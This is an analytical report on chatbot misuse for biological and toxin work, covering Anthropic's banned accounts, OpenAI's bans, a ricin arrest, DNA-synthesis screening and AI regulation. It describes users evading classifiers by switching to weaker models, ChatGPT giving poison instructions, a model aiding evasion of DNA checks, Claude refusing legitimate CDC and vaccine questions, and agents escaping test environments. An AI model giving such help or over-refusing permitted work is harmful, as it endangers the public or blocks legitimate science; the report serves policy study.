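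Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The planned research included work on mutations associated with airborne spread. All the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies.

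That estimate gives some support to Anthropic's policy of steering blocked users towards weaker models, which the crop disease conversation had cast doubt on. But the researcher evidently found the weaker models useful enough to keep using them for weeks.

In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, in about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The classifier allowed the work because its stated focus was weakening a virus. Anthropic noted that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

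The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were. By design, the classifier mostly did not interfere with either researcher's work.

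Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule and might still be using Claude for it.

### How far Anthropic established intent

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." In all five cases, Anthropic suspected ties to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate concealment, or both, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams.

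Hiding a location is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because anyone in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude for any purpose. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, but a scientist might also want to keep unpublished or sensitive government work from a foreign company.

Anthropic argued that sophisticated weapons developers would make their work look beneficial, and that some scientists might not know its real purpose. It gave the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. This is a fair warning, but it makes suspicion hard to disprove, because work that looks exactly like medical research, even to the people doing it, could still be part of a weapons programme.

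Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic had established. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. The five published cases are therefore a selection of the most worrying ones.

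ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The cases also support policies the company already favoured, such as regional restrictions and vetted access. But a company interested only in its image would probably have left out how quickly the banned operator returned.

Nobody knows how many similar projects Anthropic missed. It found the chikungunya platform after one application triggered the classifier, and the platform hid its users' conversations by using a service that didn't retain them. A scientist who avoided the blocked subjects might never have attracted attention. Anthropic could estimate how many cases it missed by hiring biologists to behave like covert users and counting how many its investigators caught, but the report gives no such figure.

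### OpenAI's account bans

OpenAI's bans became public through the press. On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. Many poisons could kill one person but would be useless for a mass attack.

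CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a surge in these queries after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. But OpenAI also began introducing stricter biological safeguards that summer, so better detection may explain some of the surge.

ChatGPT answered some of these users with step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later judged some of the exchanges "deadly accurate". The Active Site trial suggests that accurate instructions may still be too hard for a beginner to carry out, but this is less reassuring for poisons, because some are much easier to make than a virus. OpenAI intended its safeguards to stop such answers, but it banned the users only after ChatGPT had replied.

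OpenAI did not report the users to the authorities. It told The Wall Street Journal that it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger, so it presumably decided that none of these qualified. It may have been right, since novelists, bored teenagers and people testing the chatbot also ask about poisons. But OpenAI has not published the evidence, and the police might have known things about some of the users that the company did not.

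No US federal law required OpenAI to report them, according to CybersecAsia. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) made a similar point about the five Claude cases, which Anthropic had blocked voluntarily.

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives had told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. Anthropic's experience would show that this concern was reasonable, but it also suited OpenAI commercially.

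### The arrest in Gujarat

Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician whom they accused of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract ricin, a lethal toxin, from castor beans. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for advice on the preparations.

The arrest appears from the court case to have taken place in November 2025, although the newspaper dated it to August. According to the prosecution's account in Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*, the authorities found the doctor that month with three unlicensed pistols, 30 live cartridges, cash and four litres of castor oil. The prosecution also alleged that the doctor had set up a laboratory at home, sworn loyalty in a video sent to a handler, and planned mass killings in large cities.

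A special court refused bail in August 2026. The judge thought that a physician must have known how dangerous ricin was, and that the home laboratory and the guns showed malicious intent. The ruling was not a conviction. Under India's main anti-terrorism law, a judge must refuse bail if there are reasonable grounds to think the accusation is true on its face.

The doctor's intent is much clearer than intent in Anthropic's cases, but the chatbot's role is less clear. Chavda doesn't mention AI when reporting on the bail hearing, so the public evidence of the chatbot's role is mainly the investigator's remark. OpenAI's spokesperson said that, based on public reports, the doctor had sought information already accessible online. Google's spokesperson said the company didn't have enough information to comment.

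Ricin is an old and well-documented poison, so OpenAI's defence is more plausible here than it was for some of the transcripts that alarmed Kevin Esvelt and David Relman. But OpenAI addressed only the doctor's request and not ChatGPT's reply.

Even the full conversations might not show whether AI made a difference. The doctor had medical training and, allegedly, a handler and weapons, and might have got equally far with library books. The Google searches make this even harder to judge, because a search engine that writes its own AI answers is partly a chatbot.

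### Why a good monitor flags mostly innocent people

Would-be attackers like the one alleged in Gujarat are extremely rare among people who ask chatbots about biology, so they are hard to find even with an accurate monitor.

Suppose two million people ask a chatbot about biology in a month, and 20 of them are planning an attack. (All the numbers here are invented.) A monitor that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 19 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 530 would be dangerous.

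Catching the twentieth attacker would hardly change that ratio. Cutting false alarms by 90% would help far more, but the monitor would still flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the 19 attackers.

Now suppose staff review all 10,000 or so of the original flagged accounts, and clear 99% of the innocent users and one attacker. That leaves 18 attackers and about 100 innocent people, so roughly 85% of the users who fail both checks are still innocent.

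The right response to a flag therefore depends on how much it would hurt an innocent person. Sending a question to a weaker model may give a student a slightly worse answer, while a ban could interrupt months of someone's work, and a police visit would be worse. Reporting every flagged user would also give the police too many false leads, which is a good reason for OpenAI to be selective but not for it to report nobody.

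Investigators are more likely to find misuse if they search a group in which it is more common. Anthropic did this when it searched for activity linked to adversarial state institutions, but most of what it found was still ordinary science.

### Scientists whom Claude refused

According to Constantin, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Hantaviruses, which people usually catch from rodents, can cause fatal lung or kidney disease. The CDC investigates such outbreaks in the US, so its researchers are among the people Anthropic would least want to block.

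The public account of the incident omits the number of researchers, what they asked, which version of Claude they were using and how long the problem lasted. The refusals may have delayed urgent work, or the researchers may have switched to another chatbot and carried on. Harm from refusals is as hard to establish as harm from answers, because both require knowing what would otherwise have happened.

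A complaint from May 2026 suggests that the filters were broad. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell reports that a user of the forum Hacker News asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Claude paused the chat and displayed a notice that its safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats". It offered to continue with Sonnet 4, one of the two models that the bird flu researcher had used for weeks.

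Fable 5's filters were broader still when it was released in June. Several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping users' prompts and answers for 30 days. The chikungunya case shows why the company wants those records, but a drug developer with valuable secrets might object just as strongly.

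Professional biologists still had little access to Fable 5 after the August update. Anthropic acknowledged that much legitimate work resembles dangerous work. For example, researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A chemist starting a similar project today might look much like the venom researcher whom Anthropic banned.

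Anthropic concluded from its five cases that trusted access was the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities. This should work well for the CDC, because the agency is easy to identify and its staff have an obvious reason to ask about hantavirus. The main difficulty for such users is timing, because an outbreak can start before anyone has applied, and a programme that takes weeks to approve a laboratory won't help in the first few days.

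Vetting is much less useful for finding out what research is for. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and the toxin researcher was part of a national public programme. Both would probably have looked respectable on an application if their countries had been eligible. A scientist in a programme like Biopreparat could also describe the project honestly but be wrong about its purpose.

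Trusted access also doesn't help honest scientists in countries that Anthropic excludes. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts in its search were ordinary civilian work, but the scientists doing it had no permitted way to use Claude, however harmless their questions were.

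## What companies and governments did after the reports

Ten days after The New York Times published its account of the anthrax test, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter about biological weapons. They asked US legislators to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check who each customer is and what they are buying. The letter came out late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

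The letter joined a campaign that was already under way when the newspaper articles appeared. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill with the same aim in January, three months before the first article. The letter's full text, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), doesn't mention the institute. The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. No public evidence shows that the newspaper's reporting prompted the letter, but it may have helped the letter get noticed, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cited it when covering the letter in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*.

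### How DNA screening works

Laboratories can order genes online as custom-made strands of DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that co-organised the letter, describes two checks that sellers can make before shipping. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and can distinguish a piece of the smallpox virus from the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein. The seller also looks up the customer's publications and employer and checks sanctions lists. The letter's signatories also want sellers to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order that got through.

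The Institute for Progress and its research partners considered more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A seller can tell almost nothing about a buyer's purpose from an order for pipettes. The market for gene-length DNA is also small, with roughly 200 companies. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the US and 11% in the EU, so a few governments could regulate most of them.

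Checking sequences is cheap, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free tools that do it. Checking customers takes more work, but one study found that AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without reducing accuracy. Many companies still don't screen, because they would pay for a benefit that goes mostly to the public and might lose business to a competitor that doesn't screen. Staff at the Institute for Progress had a short fragment of the Ebola virus's genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions.

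In the think tank's model, raising the share of sellers that screen orders from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing, but the benefit rose quickly once more than half of them screened. The think tank's target is for 80% of sellers to screen and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures held for an order sent to a random seller, screening would stop it 72% of the time, but someone who could try two sellers would get at least one order through about 48% of the time. Blocking alone would therefore be a weak defence. Much would depend on whether anyone followed up the first blocked order, just as the effect of ChatGPT's account bans depends on whether anyone follows them up.

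The Institute for Progress is more optimistic about deterrence. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. But if 2% of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 50 has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that does, while someone planning a biological attack might place only a few orders. The comparison supports keeping attackers unsure which companies screen, but it offers little help in estimating how many companies need to screen.

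A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. The estimate must depend partly on a guess about how often synthetic DNA would otherwise cause a pandemic, and there is no known case of anyone using it to make a weapon.

The American bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), went to the Senate's commerce committee. It would direct the commerce secretary to require screening of both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcomed it as a first practical step, because the US lacks clear oversight of biological risks. In June, Quiroz-Gutierrez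 described the bill as moving slowly. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California has a similar bill. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, one of the letter's signatories argued that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules, and that a federal standard would need audits and real consequences. The EU and New Zealand have proposed screening laws, and the British government has named mandatory screening a priority.

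### A second barrier or a shifted burden

The best argument for the letter is that screening doesn't depend on any chatbot. It would apply to someone using a jailbroken Claude, an open-weight model or textbooks, and a seller can still refuse an order after a chatbot has given a dangerous answer. Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed because screening is a practical measure at a time when AI is giving more people laboratory knowledge that used to take years to learn.

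The letter is also hard to dismiss as public relations for AI companies because of who signed it. Kevin Esvelt and David Relman, who had both criticised the chatbots' safeguards in the April article, signed it. So did the heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA and would have to carry out the checks.

A more cynical reading is that the AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry. The letter contains no commitment on refusals, classifiers or outside testing, so signing it required little of them. If screening becomes law, a company could also cite that law in its defense the next time its chatbot gives out a recipe. OpenAI has since supported rules for its own industry. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for safety requirements and for stronger public bodies to test models before release, although the paper is mostly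 about hacking.

Screening seems worth having whatever the companies' motives were, but it would have done little about the threat in the anthrax test. The Institute for Progress argues for screening mainly to guard against engineered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Anthrax bacteria occur in nature and ricin comes from castor beans, so people can obtain either without ordering a gene. Other American laws cover some of this gap by restricting who may hold anthrax bacteria and, since 2001, by making it easier to prosecute people for possessing a dangerous agent without proving that they meant to build a weapon. But these laws may help only once the police know where to look.

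DNA screening also depends partly on chatbot safeguards. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers off, almost never refused to help evade DNA sellers' checks. The Institute for Progress treats AI-assisted evasion as a problem for later, because an attacker can currently use a seller that doesn't screen. That order of priorities is sensible, but it means that chatbots' refusals to help with evasion will matter more once screening is mandatory.

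### What could force a developer to repair a weakness

DNA screening puts no duty on chatbot developers, but several other arrangements put some pressure on them. Most of these predate the anthrax test or grew out of other events, such as AI agents breaking out of test environments in 2026.

| Arrangement | Covers biological safeguards | Requires outside testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
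| Testing by the UK institute | Yes | No, companies take part voluntarily | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Yes for companies that signed the code, with exceptions | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through the company's own safety framework | No, but companies must disclose how far they used it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, in much the same way | No | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
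| White House accord | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Outside auditors, but not necessarily attacks on safeguards | None, because it is voluntary |

### Britain

The British arrangement tests biological safeguards most directly but has the least legal force. The institute lost access to new models in September 2026 because of a White House request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It regained access after 17 days, but only legislation could give it a right to see the models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

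The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it still has not. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, independently verify a company's safety claims or halt a release. The MPs also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

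Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Agreeing on those principles could take a long time.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to another voluntary text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles and commit the companies to a "human-centred approach" to AI. The charity that drafted them, the Ditchley Foundation, has no power to enforce them.

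In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, the AI Security Institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to work with them on technical practices that could later become formal standards. The statement was part of the government's response to rapid progress in AI, and it emphasises risks that now arise while companies are still developing a model. Those include risks from a company's own agents, a different problem from customers jailbreaking a finished chatbot.

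Voluntary standards can still matter because legislators or auditors may adopt them later. Under a standard for biological safeguards, for example, a company might let the original testers try to bypass a fix before releasing it.

*Updates on AISI's work* summarises two pieces of biological research that the institute also published on 26 October. In one, the institute studied open-weight protein models and found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective and selective safeguard, though further training might undo it. In the other, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools is less useful.

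### The European Union

The European Commission comes closest to having the power to order a company to fix its model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month. Under the AI Act, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about an EU-wide risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk and fine it if it fails to comply. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million.

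The act is vague about what companies must do about biological risks. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. Every signatory must assess four risks, one of which is that a model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons significantly easier to acquire or use. Signatories must have safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

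OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments, and Meta refused to sign. Knowingly leaving a universal jailbreak for biology unfixed would seem hard to reconcile with the code. But the code doesn't require perfect safeguards, so a company could argue that its remaining defences, such as account bans, kept the risk acceptable.

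Enforcement will depend on people who can tell whether a repair works. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, raised concerns that the EU's AI Office lacked this capacity and cited the British institute as a model because it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If that is still true, the EU has the legal powers, but many of the people who would know how to use them work at the British institute.

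The Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so the Commission's first major cases probably won't be about biology.

### California and New York

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest frontier AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its examples include expert-level help with a biological weapon.

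A company's legal obligations depend largely on what it has written in its framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to repair every universal jailbreak for biology within 30 days, and another promises only to "respond appropriately". If both take six months, the first may have broken the law, but the second probably hasn't.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could therefore use much the same defence in court that they used against the April transcripts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines these mainly in terms of actual harm and models that escape or deceive their developers. A jailbreak that government testers found in an authorised test would probably not count.

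New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law in most respects and takes effect in January 2027. Both states' maximum penalties are small for companies of this size. California's is $1 million, about half what the Active Site laboratory trial cost.

The laws do cover some models that the public can't use. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all require developers to plan for and report on risks from using models internally. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. The gap in filters on Anthropic's contractor chats is a reason to take the biological risks of internal use seriously, as well as the hacking risks.

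Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements SB 53 will influence AI rules elsewhere in the US and abroad. Biological safeguards may depend heavily on whether the state accepts vague frameworks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). SpaceX owns xAI, so the six companies include the makers of all four chatbots in the outside comparisons.

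Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to hire their auditors. Until then, it isn't settled what the auditors should check. An auditor might check only whether a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures, which would reveal little about whether a determined person can get a bioweapon recipe from its chatbot. A useful standard would require the auditor to list the serious jailbreaks that outsiders had reported, check what the company did about each one, and arrange for someone independent to try to get past the fixes.

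Gomez (2025) writes in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors do better work when they see more technical information, but sharing it increases the risk of a leak. Keeping audits in-house reduces that risk but makes the auditors somewhat less independent. The problem is especially awkward for biological safeguards, because the evidence an auditor most needs to see includes working jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced.

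*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, goes much further than the accord. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the CDC sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Developers would no longer decide for themselves when a model needs strong biological safeguards or whether a fix was good enough.
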